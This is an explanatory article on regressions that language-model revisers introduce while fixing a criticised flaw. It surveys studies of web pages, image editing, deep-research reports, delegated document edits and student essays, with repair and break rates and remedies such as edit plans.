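# Regressions introduced when a revision fixes a criticised flaw

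## What a regression is and why a score on the fix alone misses it

People and language models often improve a piece of work in rounds. Someone produces a draft, a person or a model writes a critique saying that the draft has a particular flaw, and a reviser (also a person or a model) produces a new version in response. Programmers have long reviewed each other's code this way, teachers do it with essays, and researchers now build systems in which language models fill all the roles. A regression is damage done by the revision, where something that was right in the old version is wrong, missing or worse in the new one. The term comes from software, where it means a feature that worked until somebody changed the code.

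Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a small, clear case of a regression in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*. They trained a language model, in a system called WebLoop, to write, criticise and revise interactive web pages. One page let users like posts. The critic, which reads a page's requirements and source code but gets no test results, correctly noted that the page gave no feedback when a user liked something. While adding the feedback, the reviser confused whether this particular user had liked the post with how many likes the post had in total. The draft had passed an automated check that runs the page in a real browser to see whether the count updates properly, but the revised page failed it.

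The reviser had instructions to preserve working features that the critic had not flagged. It also had instructions to delete the code for every flagged feature and rewrite it from scratch, because the model otherwise tends to copy its earlier page and ignore the critique. The same button controls both the like count and the liked state, so the second instruction may well have overridden the first.

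### Why researchers judge a critique by the revision

A critic of a maths solution can tell that it is wrong and still give a useless account of why. It is simpler to check only the critic's verdict of right or wrong than to check a revision, but this misses useless explanations. For *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people read critiques from a benchmark that checks only the verdict. About 30% of the critiques were of low quality, and most of those (26 of the 30 percentage points) came with a correct verdict. *RealCritic* therefore scores a critique by the accuracy of the corrected solution that follows it.

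Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) introduced *Self-Refine*, in which one model drafts an answer, writes feedback on it and revises it. As evidence for the method, they reported that refined outputs scored higher than one-step answers in human and automatic evaluations, by an average of about 20 percentage points over seven tasks.

Judging a critique by the revision is sensible, but it makes regressions a measurement problem, because someone has to decide which parts of the two versions to compare. A fix-only score checks only whether the reviser addressed the target, the flaw they were asked to fix. Under such a score, a revision of the like button could get full marks even with the count broken. Comparing overall quality has a different problem, which is that gains and losses cancel out. Madaan and colleagues ran into this with acronyms, where one aspect of the output could improve from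 round to round while another declined. They had the model score each aspect separately and used those scores to choose an output.

The cause of a regression is also hard to identify. In *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) asked a model to revise pieces of writing that scored 72.33 on average. The average rose by 2.78 points with critiques from their best critic, by 0.97 with no critique, and by 0.55 when good critiques were shuffled so that each went to the wrong text. Part of the improvement therefore comes from the second attempt itself. Presumably a second attempt can also introduce mistakes, whatever the critique says. In the like-button case, the critique was sound and the reviser made the mistake.

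### The before-and-after table

The way out is to record, for each thing that can be right or wrong, its state before the revision and its state after. Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues (2026), in *LEDGE*, do this for pictures. A generator draws an image from a prompt such as one asking for four handbags, a critic inspects the image and may write an editing instruction, and an image editor carries it out. A verifier V then gives 1 if the image satisfies the prompt and 0 if it does not. With x for the original image, x′ for the edited one and p for the prompt, the definitions are:

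- repair: V(x, p) = 0 and V(x′, p) = 1
- regression: V(x, p) = 1 and V(x′, p) = 0

Here is the full table for 2,212 images from the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, with an off-the-shelf model as the critic.

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Right before (888) | 865 preserved | 23 regressions |
| Wrong before (1,324) | 226 repairs | 1,098 still wrong |

To find out whether such a result could be luck, Agarwal and colleagues use the exact McNemar test, which comes down to tossing coins. Set aside the images that passed both times and those that failed both times, since they carry no information about the direction of change. Only the repairs and the regressions remain. If editing had no tendency to help or to harm, each of these would be a repair or a regression with equal chance, like a fair coin. The p-value is the probability that fair coins would split at least as unevenly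 as the data did, in either direction. On images from a stronger generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the same critic produced 59 repairs and 11 regressions. Seventy fair coins split 59 to 11 or worse about four times in a billion. (The calculation treats the images as independent. They come four to a prompt, so they are not quite, though at these odds it hardly matters.)

The test only assesses the balance between repairs and regressions, so a reader also needs the two counts. Thirty repairs and thirty regressions would give a p-value of 1, the same as one of each. Three hundred repairs and two hundred regressions would give a tiny p-value, even though the revision had ruined two hundred good images.

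The number of regressions counted also depends on what one entry in the table covers. In LEDGE an entry is a whole image, which hides some damage. As a reference, LEDGE compiled "oracle" instructions, which are correct edits written from the benchmark's record of what is wrong with each failed image. These produced 512 repairs and could not produce any regressions, because the oracle edits only images that already fail. Yet 812 images still failed afterwards, and in 9.5% of those (about 77) the edit had violated a requirement that held before. Those violations would count as regressions if each requirement had its own entry, as in WebLoop's page checks. The image benchmark also checks only the objects, counts, colours and positions named in the prompt, so an editor could spoil the rest of the scene without changing any entry.

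Chance alone can also produce apparent repairs and regressions. If a system that answers any question correctly 80% of the time is tested twice without being changed, on average 16% of the questions will look like repairs and another 16% like regressions. *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains* (2026), a study of memory systems that are revised repeatedly, guards against this by counting only stable changes. A question can count as broken only if the old version answered it correctly in both of two evaluations.

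### Three things a score can report

Fix-only scores are in current use, sometimes under names that suggest a broader measure. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) writes a list of criteria for each answer, 8.4 on average, and then produces a separate critique and rewrite for each criterion. A judge model compares each rewrite with the original on that criterion. It rated 73.17% of the rewrites better and 20.11% unchanged, which gives a "non-degradation rate" of 93.28%. The remaining 6.72% were worse on the criterion they were meant to improve. A rewrite that made an answer clearer but introduced an arithmetic error would still count as an improvement on the clarity criterion. Kim and colleagues also use a target-only measure, which scores how faithfully the reviser followed the critique, and they instruct the judge to ignore overall writing quality. They report the overall gain alongside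 this score, which is the right way to use it.

A net score compares the whole work before and after revision. Meng and colleagues define a critique's helpfulness as the average reward of the pages revised under it, minus the reward of the draft. The reward combines how many of the prescribed interactions work and how many of the requirements are met. Damage lowers this score, but if a revision fixes one requirement and breaks another of equal weight, helpfulness is zero, the same as if the revision had changed nothing.

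The main result in *RealCritic* is also a net score. When models critique solutions written by other models, about half of those solutions are correct to begin with, and GPT-4o ended at 55.1%. Out of a hundred solutions, that could mean five repairs and no regressions, or thirty repairs and twenty-five regressions. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to use a critic on finished work. Tang and colleagues separate the two directions in a later analysis. They found gains of 30 to 45 points from wrong to right on basic tests, and losses of 15 to 30 points from right to wrong on two specialised ones.

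Reporting repairs and regressions separately can change which method looks best. Besides testing their critic, Agarwal and colleagues quoted the prompt to the editor with a generic instruction to make the image match it and to leave a correct image alone.

| Instruction from | Repairs | Regressions | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic text | 246 | 63 | +183 |
| Critic | 226 | 23 | +203 |

Counting only repairs would favour the generic instruction. The net change favours the critic, though the difference between the two methods is within chance (p = 0.33). The critic edited only 65 of the 888 correct images, but it broke 23 of those 65, more than a third. The generic instruction was applied to all 888 and broke 7%. The critic's advantage therefore comes from leaving most correct images alone, and its instructions are no better than the generic one. Neither a repair count nor a net score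 would have shown this. *LEDGE* ends by recommending that work on correction report both repairs and regressions, and some newer training methods base a critic's reward directly on the four cells of the table.

### How a 90% success rate can make a report worse

In an invented example, a report meets 12 of its 20 requirements. A critique targets one of the eight unmet requirements, and the reviser fixes it 90% of the time. But in rewriting the report, the reviser has a 30% chance of losing each of the 12 requirements it already met.

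The fix-only score is 90%, but the expected number of requirements met falls from 12 to 12 × 0.7 + 0.9 = 9.3 after the revision, a net loss of almost three. If the losses are independent, only about one revision in seventy keeps all twelve.

How low would the loss rate have to be for the revision to break even? Write n for the number of requirements already met, s for the chance that the fix succeeds and b for the chance of losing any one met requirement. The revision gains s on average and loses n × b, so it breaks even when

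b = s / n = 0.9 / 12 = 7.5%.

This assumes that all requirements matter equally, that each is either met or unmet, and that the revision does not fix any of the other seven flaws by accident. The losses don't have to be independent, since averages add up either way. If the target matters more than the rest, the tolerable loss rate rises in proportion. For example, fixing a dangerous error in a medical report may justify losing several minor requirements.

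The more requirements a draft already meets, the lower the loss rate at which a revision breaks even. At 19 requirements met out of 20, that rate is 4.7%. Fixing several flaws in one pass can offset a higher loss rate. With five targets and the same success rate, the expected gain is 4.5 against an expected loss of 3.6, so even the careless reviser comes out ahead, provided that the larger rewrite does not raise the loss rate, which it might. Revisions that break even on average can still cause frequent regressions. At a loss rate of 7.5%, again with independent losses, about 61% of revisions would break something. The loss rate of 0.3 in the example is made up; the next section gives rates that researchers measured on real reports.

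### Kinds of damage

All this assumes that somebody has written down what was right about the draft. For new bugs, somebody often has. The like count is an example, because an existing check passed before the revision and failed after it. A true sentence that a reviser makes false also belongs in this group, if someone checks it again.

Lost content is harder to catch because a shortened report can still read well without it. A reviser asked to tighten an argument may drop a caveat or a citation from the paragraph it rewrites, and the loss is recorded only if the dropped item was already on a list of requirements.

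A revision can also over-edit, changing the style or scope of the work more than the fix needs, whether or not anything breaks. For example, it might repair the argument in a student's essay but replace the student's voice, or rewrite a whole function to fix a bug that needed a one-line change, with every test still passing. Whether over-editing also counts as a regression depends on what the author wanted to keep, and a critique about something else seldom includes that information.

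## Research reports revised on user feedback

A deep research agent is a language model, or several working together, that searches the web and writes a long report with citations on what it finds. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well such agents revise a report when the user asks for a change. In one example, the user asked only for more varied sentence lengths in a profile of the software company Palantir. The new version had punchier sentences, but it left out Foundry, the company's product for commercial clients, and most of a paragraph on how the company went public.

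Nobody had told the agent to keep Foundry, so dropping it was a regression only if the report needed it. Chen and colleagues judge such cases with MR DRE, a test suite that grades every version of a report against the same list of requirements, which experts had already written for each research question.

### Grading each version against the same list

The 266 questions come from three datasets: ResearchRubrics and Dr. Bench, which cover general topics, and ResearcherBench, which covers AI research. Depending on the dataset, a question has 13 to 26 criteria on average. The judge, the language model GPT-4.1-mini, gives the report a score s on each criterion: 0 if the content is absent, 0.5 if it is partly there and 1 if it is complete. Each criterion also has a weight w for its importance, and the coverage of the report is the weighted average:

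coverage = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

(A few criteria describe things a report should avoid, such as misinformation. They have negative weights, the denominator leaves them out, and a rise in their score counts as damage.)

A model also simulates the user. For content feedback, the system randomly picks one or more criteria that the draft does not fully meet, and the model uses the judge's explanation of the score to turn them into an everyday request. One simulated user complained that a report on training data "misses that important insight about data quality over quantity". For format feedback, the model adapts one of 21 stock requests, such as adding a glossary or putting key terms in bold. The third kind of feedback is always the same sentence: "Please reflect on your current report and revise it."

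Two of the researchers checked 50 content requests and 50 format requests. They found all of them natural and about nine in ten specific to the draft. They also judged that an agent could carry out every format request without changing the content, so the agent is responsible for any content lost after one.

Two measures then compare the versions:

- incorporation rate = targets with s = 1 after the revision / all targets
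- break rate = criteria with s > 0 before the revision and a lower s after it / all criteria with s > 0 before it

Format requests don't target a criterion, so a judge model decides whether the agent did what the user asked. The incorporation rate alone would measure only fixes. The break rate also accounts for damage, but it counts every drop in a criterion's score equally, whatever its size. If ten criteria have some credit and three of them fall from 1 to 0.5, the break rate is 30%, even though the report still half covers all three.

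### What the agents fixed and what they broke

Chen and colleagues tested OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, LangChain's Open Deep Research (running mostly on GPT-4.1-mini) and two agents with downloadable weights, Tongyi Deep Research and DR Tulu. Each content request named one target. The rates below are percentages after one revision, averaged over the three datasets.

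| Agent | Content: incorporated | Content: broken | Format: incorporated | Format: broken | Reflect: broken | Broken, mean of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 93.6 | 29.7 | 98.5 | 14.8 | 14.9 | 19.8 |
| Sonar | 92.6 | 34.3 | 85.5 | 27.8 | 20.5 | 27.5 |
| LangChain | 93.0 | 38.6 | 91.1 | 23.9 | 8.5 | 23.7 |
| Tongyi | 90.2 | 31.5 | 94.3 | 23.2 | 9.9 | 21.5 |
| DR Tulu | 90.3 | 23.5 | 94.9 | 14.0 | 11.4 | 16.3 |

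The agents did what users asked more than 90% of the time, except for Sonar on format feedback. But in revising, they broke on average about 31% of the criteria they had already covered when the feedback was on content, 21% when it was on format, and 13% when they were told to reflect. The 16–28% range in Chen and colleagues' abstract comes from the last column of the table, which also includes the reflection setting, where breakage is lowest. A user who asks for one specific addition should expect to lose 24–39% of the criteria the report already covered.

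At the average rates for content feedback, a revision with one target breaks even only if the draft meets about three requirements, and most of these drafts met many more. Coverage therefore usually fell after the agent added what the user wanted. Four of the five agents lost coverage on all three datasets, by 0.9 to 11.5 points. The fifth, DR Tulu, broke the least, and its coverage stayed roughly level. Format requests lowered coverage for every agent on every dataset, by 1 to 16.2 points.

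The break rate makes the damage look bigger than it is. LangChain's agent started at an average coverage of 58% and broke 38.6% of what it had covered. If each break had been total, the agent would have lost about 22 points and regained five or six from the requested fix, for a net loss of 16 or 17. It actually lost 8.5. About half of the expected loss did not occur, either because some breaks were only partial or because the agent also met other criteria that nobody had asked about. Chen and colleagues do not report those unrequested repairs separately.

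Specific requests do more harm than vague ones, and Chen and colleagues suggest this is because specific targets lead to more aggressive edits. One of their failure cases fits this explanation. A user asked for more about R1 in a report on DeepSeek's models, and the revised report opened with R1's architecture, whereas the original had opened with an earlier model, V3. The agent seems to have taken a request for an addition as a new description of the topic.

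### Lost citations

Coverage does not measure whether sources support a report's claims, so MR DRE checks this separately. A model extracts the individual claims from a report, the system fetches the pages cited for them, and the judge decides whether the pages support the claims. Citation faithfulness is the share of cited claims that the pages support, and claim groundedness is the share of all claims, cited or not, that they support.

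Sonar did worst here. When Chen and colleagues told it to reflect and revise, 68% of its revised reports had no citations. Its faithfulness fell by 56 to 67 points, depending on the dataset, while its coverage fell by only 5 to 7. Someone who checked only the content would have noticed slightly less coverage but missed the loss of most of the evidence. Even after formatting requests, 21% of Sonar's reports had no citations.

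OpenAI's agent lost support more gradually. Its drafts had about 21 supported claims on average, and a content revision cost it nine of them. LangChain's agent, told to reflect, added about eleven claims per report, but fewer than two more had support. DR Tulu kept its number of supported claims almost unchanged. (Chen and colleagues left Tongyi out of this part because its developers did not train it to cite.)

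### Later rounds undo earlier fixes

On a subset of 75 questions, Chen and colleagues extended the test to three revisions of each draft, with one new content target each time. By the third revision, OpenAI's agent was 9 points of coverage behind an ideal reviser that makes every requested fix and breaks nothing, and Sonar was 26 points behind. OpenAI's and LangChain's agents and DR Tulu gained coverage over the rounds as their average break rate fell from 33% to 21%. Tongyi and Sonar gained little coverage or lost some.

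The agents also broke their own earlier repairs. After one revision Sonar had met 90% of its targets, but by the fourth version it met only 66% of all the targets it had received so far. Each of its reports had three targets by then: a new one, one that had been through a further revision and one that had been through two. If Sonar meets each new target 90% of the time, and each fix survives a later revision with probability q, then

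0.9 × (1 + q + q²) / 3 = 0.66

which gives q ≈ 0.70. So each later revision destroyed about 30% of the earlier fixes, close to the rate at which Sonar broke covered content in general. The user's earlier requests were still in the agent's input, and they seem to have given the fixes no protection. (The calculation assumes that Sonar never restores a fix once it has lost it.) A user who checks each fix when it arrives and then moves on would never notice.

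All five agents gained more coverage when a request included more targets. This is partly because one rewrite then brings several repairs, but the break rate fell too. Chen and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that agents edit less disruptively when they have more to fix. Part of the drop could come from how the break rate is defined. A half-met criterion counts as covered even when it is a target, and the more of these the user mentions, the fewer the agent is likely to damage. Either way, a user with five complaints is probably better off sending them together than in five rounds.

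### An edit plan and a separate reviser

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies on OpenAI's agent and DR Tulu. In one, GPT-4.1 turned the user's request into a step-by-step edit plan, followed by a fixed instruction to carry out only those steps and avoid rewriting the rest. In the other, they took the revision away from the research agent and gave it to a smaller general model, Qwen3-30B, with a search tool. The results for content feedback on the 75 questions were:

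| Agent | Method | Coverage change | Criteria broken | Faithfulness change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Request as written | −3.7 | 29.6% | −22.2 |
| OpenAI | Edit plan | +2.2 | 16.1% | −26.3 |
| OpenAI | Separate reviser | +5.1 | 10.7% | −30.4 |
| DR Tulu | Request as written | +0.6 | 25.6% | −4.1 |
| DR Tulu | Edit plan | +3.4 | 14.1% | +1.3 |
| DR Tulu | Separate reviser | +5.8 | 9.5% | −8.4 |

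Much of the breakage is therefore avoidable. The plan roughly halved it without any change to the agent, and the separate reviser cut it by almost two thirds. Both kept or slightly improved the incorporation rate. The model can evidently add a paragraph without losing a quarter of the report when it is told to leave the rest alone.

Neither remedy helped much with format requests. OpenAI's agent still broke 14.5% of covered criteria with the plan and 16.8% with the separate reviser, against 19.1% with neither, and DR Tulu's rate stayed near 13%. Presumably a request to vary the sentences or simplify the language gives the reviser a reason to change every paragraph, so an instruction to edit locally has little effect.

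Citations also remained a problem, except for DR Tulu with the edit plan. For example, when the separate reviser revised DR Tulu's reports in response to format feedback, groundedness fell by 20 points while faithfulness fell by 1.4. Groundedness is faithfulness multiplied by the share of claims that carry a citation, so that share must have dropped, from roughly 77% to 49%, as the reviser kept the claims but removed many of their citations.

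### How much of the breakage is the judge's doing

MR DRE could record a break where nothing had changed if its judge, GPT-4.1-mini, gave the same paragraph a 1 the first time and a 0.5 the second. To check for this, Chen and colleagues sampled 30 criteria that the judge had scored as broken, and two of the team reviewed its verdicts on the old and new reports. They agreed with 95.0% of the verdicts on the old reports and 96.7% on the new ones, as an appendix to the paper describes. Even if every disagreement meant that a break wasn't real, about nine in ten of the breaks would remain. The similar rates also suggest that the judge doesn't score revised text more harshly.

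This check catches plain misreadings well but is weaker on borderline cases, where a person might accept either 1 or 0.5 and so agree with the judge both times. The direct control would be to grade an unchanged report twice and count the "breaks", but Chen and colleagues do not report one. They set the judge's temperature to 0, which makes its output less random but does not guarantee the same verdict when the wording around a fact changes. Their significance test does not rule out an unsteady judge either. It only tests whether the break rate is above zero, and since the rate cannot be negative, inconsistent grading alone would produce a significant result.

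Other studies that repeated the same grading give some idea of how inconsistent such judges are. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini reversed its choice between two answers in about 14% of repeated trials, but this was at a temperature of 1, which makes its output much more random. Judging one specific criterion at a time seems to be more consistent. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 answers five times, and 99.2% of its verdicts on individual criteria were the same every time. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026), GPT-5 judged each criterion five times, and its verdicts differed on 2% of the criteria written by a strong model and 9% of those written by a weaker one. Both of these judges were stronger than GPT-4.1-mini, and GPT-5 chose between two grades, whereas MR DRE's judge chooses among three.

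MR DRE's own results put a better limit on judge error. LangChain's agent, when told to reflect, had a break rate of 8.5% with the same judge and criteria. That figure includes both judge error and real damage, so the rate from judge error alone is unlikely to be much higher and cannot explain the 38.6% under content feedback. The coverage scores also support the result. Random judge errors would raise some scores and lower others, so the average should stay about the same, but under content feedback average coverage fell for four of the five agents, with p-values below 0.001.

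The smaller break rates are less certain. The separate reviser's rates of about 10% are close to the rate for LangChain's agent when it revised by reflection, and an unknown share of them may be noise. DR Tulu's coverage did not fall significantly under content feedback, so the evidence for its 23.5% break rate is the human check and the comparison with its lower rate in the reflection setting.

### Agents that start again from scratch

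A likely cause of these regressions is that research agents write a new report instead of editing the old one. Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, could examine this because they ran three models inside LangChain's open agent and recorded what it did. In every round, the agent makes a new plan, runs new searches and rewrites the report from scratch, with the old report and the feedback among its inputs.

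Their feedback differs from the requests in MR DRE. A model infers what went wrong in the research from the criteria the report meets and fails, then gives advice on two or three themes without naming the criteria. For a financial analysis of the exchange operator CME Group, the advice was to use quarterly filings instead of full-year totals and to consult the complete debt disclosures. The agent followed part of the advice and recovered several figures, but it also replaced a correct net income for the first quarter of 2024 with a wrong one and dropped a $500 million note from the debt schedule.

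Over 50 tasks, one round of this advice raised scores by 8 to 15 points. The agents met 35–40% of the criteria they had failed and lost 13–17% of those they had met. This incorporation rate is lower than MR DRE's because it is calculated over all unmet criteria, including those the advice didn't address. The next round was less successful. GPT-4.1 gained 219 criteria and lost 281, and its score fell by five points. GPT-4.1-mini gained 237 and lost 211. Only DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained clearly more than it lost, 197 against 123.

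Sabharwal and colleagues then measured how much of the second version survived into the third.

| Model | Citations kept | Five-word sequences kept | Criteria lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 27.0% | 1.8% | 23.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.2% | 6.6% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 54.0% | 26.7% | 9.0% |

GPT-4.1 kept under 2% of its draft's five-word sequences, so it was in effect writing a new report on the same subject and had to get right again everything the draft had got right. Three models are too few to establish a cause, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash is also the strongest of them. But its strength alone did not prevent regressions. When the researchers told it to improve its draft without any guidance, it lost 16% of the criteria it had met, more than either GPT model did.

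In that self-reflection run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash newly met 199 criteria and stopped meeting 198 others. Chance alone would produce about the same balance if an unchanged system took the same test twice. Presumably each attempt found different facts.

Sabharwal and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1's third version improved mainly on tasks where the second had scored low (45 on average, against 66 for tasks that got worse). They conclude that another rewrite is worthwhile only when much is still missing, which the break-even rule also predicts. Chance would produce some of this pattern too, because a report that scored unusually well by luck will tend to score lower the next time, however it is revised.

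The two studies used LangChain's agent with the same main model, GPT-4.1-mini, but losses were 38.6% after a request for one addition and 14.5% after broad research advice. The tasks, judges and grading scales differ, so the gap is only suggestive, though it matches the finding that breakage falls as a request names more targets. An agent that replans its whole investigation may well narrow it when the latest instruction is narrow.

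### Newer agents

Most of the agents in these studies date from 2025, and stronger ones have replaced them. Chen and colleagues tested whether a better model solves the problem by running OpenAI's larger o3-deep-research on ten questions, at an estimated $5 to $8 per report. It broke 19.1% of covered criteria under content feedback and lost 11.3 points of coverage. Ten questions give only a rough figure, but there was no sign that the problem had gone away. The 9% figure for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, in the last round is more hopeful, but the model took more than twice as long to run as GPT-4.1.

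Revision will also matter for current agents, since their first drafts are still incomplete. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of first reports by 16 agents, the best agent, Claude Opus 5, covered 57% of the required knowledge. The test does not measure how much the agents break when they revise. Draft-then-rewrite is also no longer the only design. The agent in the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) applies its rounds of criticism to the report's plan, before there is finished prose to damage, and then has an editor make coordinated local changes to the draft. *ScaffoldAgent* (2026) includes follow-up requests in its evaluation and checks whether the agent keeps important content from the first report while carrying them out.

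### Damage over twenty edits

Working documents often go through more than four versions. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) followed documents through twenty edits in a benchmark called DELEGATE-52. The edits are tasks a user delegates, such as reorganising a file, and none responds to a critique. The results are therefore evidence about how damage accumulates when a model repeatedly rewrites a document, but not about what criticism adds to that damage.

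Each task is paired with its reverse, so the method needs no list of requirements. In one task, a model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then, in a fresh session, merges the files back into one ledger in order of date. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference is damage. Laban and colleagues wrote a program for each of 52 kinds of document that extracts the content and compares it with the original. The program for recipes treats 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter as the same but penalises a change from 200 g to 800 g. A model that did nothing would get a perfect score, so the researchers checked separately that the models attempted the tasks.

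After ten such round trips, the 19 models had lost half of the content on average. The best three at the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, had lost 19%, 27% and 29%. Programming was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models returning Python files essentially intact. In a run of a hundred edits, GPT 5.4's score fell below 60% and was still falling at the end.

The losses built up unevenly. GPT 5.4 scored 94.3% after one round trip and would have ended at 56% if it had lost the same proportion on each further trip, but it ended at 71.5%. Within a single run, a model often returned the document almost perfectly several times and then lost 10 to 30 points in one trip. These large drops made up at least 80% of every model's total loss. Gemini 3.1 Pro had one in 6.5% of its runs after the first round trip and in 38% by the tenth, so a user who found no errors in its first edit would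 have learned little about the quality of its twentieth.

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a model to find the damage. In tests by Laban and colleagues, general-purpose similarity measures, including GPT 5.4 as a judge, captured at most a quarter of the variation in their purpose-built scores. A list like MR DRE's will usually catch a missing topic, but it will catch an altered figure only if a criterion requires that figure.

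The four GPT models that Laban and colleagues tested scored six points lower on average with a basic set of editing tools than without them. The models often used the tools to write out whole files rather than replace individual lines. Microsoft's clarification, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, describes the benchmark as a stress test and notes that production systems can reduce such damage with verification and specialised tools. Progress has also been fast. GPT 4o, from November 2024, ended at 14.7%, and GPT 5.4 came 16 months later.

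*RevGuard* (2026) takes the decision about what to preserve away from the editing model. Before an edit, one model proposes a contract that specifies which parts of the document may change, another reviews it, and a program sets the final terms. The editing model can then prepare and preview its changes but cannot quietly widen the contract to fit them. The contract still needs the right scope, because one that is too broad can let an agent with permission to change a title also delete a citation, and one that is too narrow blocks edits the user wanted.

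## Student essays revised on expert feedback

Experts can list in advance what a research report should contain. An opinion essay also has to preserve its author's own view and wording, which an outside expert can't list. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) looked for changes to the author's view and wording without relying on such a list. They had language models revise essays that students had already revised themselves, and gave the models the same expert feedback the students had received.

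### The students' own revisions as a baseline

The essays come from the collection presented in *ArgRewrite V.2* (Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues, 2022). After reading the same article, 86 people, mostly university students, each wrote a newspaper opinion piece on whether self-driving cars benefit society. They had to explain both sides briefly and then choose one. A few days later, each received personal feedback from an expert on two or three strengths and two or three weaknesses, and revised the essay. In one sample, the expert told the writer that the essay's stance was unclear, that its ideas came in an inconsistent order and that it had no rebuttal. The revisions predate ChatGPT's release, so the second drafts are the writers' own work.

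The student and the model revise the same draft from the same critique, so differences between their revisions come from the reviser. The student also knows what the essay was supposed to mean, so the student's revision gives an estimate of how much change the critique called for. Without such an estimate, it is hard to tell whether a model changed too much.

The estimate may be too low, because the students probably left much of the criticism unresolved, and a reviser who dealt with all of it would have to change more than they did. In *Effective Interfaces for Student-Driven Revision Sessions for Argumentative Writing* (Afrin, Kashefi and colleagues, 2021), two experienced instructors scored the drafts on a scale from 10 to 40, and the average rose only from 23.6 on the first draft to 24.9 on the second. Abdulhai and colleagues did not score whether the models had addressed the feedback,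 so some of the models' larger changes may be fixes that the students never made.

### How far the models moved the essays

The three models, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, were small production models. Each revised the essays under five instructions: revise the essay, revise it while keeping a similar length (which the researchers call "minimal"), revise it for grammar, finish it, and expand on its ideas. Large changes are unsurprising under the last two.

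Abdulhai and colleagues measured changes in meaning with embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers that work like coordinates, placing texts with similar content close together. The researchers reduced these coordinates to a two-dimensional map that keeps the directions in which the drafts differ most. On this map, the students' revisions are short arrows pointing in many directions, while the models' revisions are longer, nearly parallel arrows that end in a region without any student essays. Under the general instruction, GPT-5 mini moved the essays furthest and Claude moved them least. The pattern also appeared with a second embedding model.

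A simpler measure compares how often each word occurs. Write p for a word's share of the draft, q for its share of the revision and m for the average of the two. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, summed over all words, is

½ Σ p log(p/m) + ½ Σ q log(q/m)

This measure is zero if both versions use every word in the same proportions, and it grows as those proportions differ more. The table shows the measure for Claude, along with changes in two parts of speech for all three models.

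| Change from the first draft | Students | Models, general instruction | Models, "minimal" instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | typically under 5% | down 40–60% | down 31–56% |
| Adjectives | typically under 5% | up 57–90% | up 40–87% |
| Word divergence (Claude) | about 0.2–0.3 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Abdulhai and colleagues also counted words that a standard lexicon links to emotions. General revisions contained 37–54% more positive words, 24–38% more negative words and 17–53% more words related to trust, while the students' counts typically changed by less than 5%. The paper's introduction describes positive and negative sentiment as roughly doubling, which is more than these figures support. The models' versions also scored higher on a word-count measure of formal, analytical language. Both measures can rise together because a lexicon ignores context. For example, a dry new paragraph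 about the dangers of software failure adds negative words without making the essay more emotional.

### What an embedding shift can show

None of these measures distinguishes damage from a good response to the feedback. A writer whose essay has no rebuttal needs to add one, and the new paragraph will change both the vocabulary and the embedding. Kashefi and colleagues counted 997 sentence-level changes of content in the first round of revision, and 630 changes of wording, spelling or order. By their counts, the students modified or deleted about half of the sentences in their first drafts. These extensive revisions produced only short arrows, which suggests that the map responds more to wholesale rewording than to changes in the argument.

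An embedding can also miss a serious change. Adding "not" to the last sentence of an essay can reverse its conclusion while leaving its topic and nearly all its words the same. In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) used similarity scores from MiniLM, one of the embedding models in Abdulhai and colleagues' study, as evidence that rewriting preserves content. When newer models rewrote personal stories, the average similarity between original and rewrite was 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. Both findings can be true, because a revised essay can be much closer to its draft than to an unrelated text and still have moved further than the student's revision did.

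The common direction of the models' revisions is harder to dismiss. The experts worked from one rubric, so they may have asked many students for the same things, such as a clearer thesis. But if those requests had caused the common direction, the students' own revisions should show at least a trace of it, and they scatter on the map instead. The direction therefore seems to come from a tendency in the models. Whether that tendency damages an essay depends on what the author wanted to keep.

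### The narrow instructions

The argument that the models did damage rests mainly on the most restrictive instructions. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the minimal instruction in the body of their paper as allowing only necessary corrections. The actual prompt, given in the appendix, was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." This limits the length but encourages new wording throughout. Claude changed word choice more under this instruction than under the general one, as the table shows. The large shifts in this condition are therefore poor evidence that models ignore a request for restraint.

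The grammar prompt was narrower, since it asked the model to revise the essay for grammar. But the model also received the expert's feedback, which might complain of a missing rebuttal or an unclear thesis. As with the like button in WebLoop, the reviser had two instructions that pulled in different directions. Abdulhai and colleagues also ran the grammar condition without the feedback, and the shifts were much smaller:

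| Embedding shift under the grammar instruction | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.033 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.013 | 0.042 |

About two-thirds of the shift appears only when the critique is present. The models made fairly light edits when they had only grammar to fix, but a critique in the input led them to do more than the instruction asked. When a reviser is given both a critique and a limit on the scope of the edit, the critique will probably weaken the limit.

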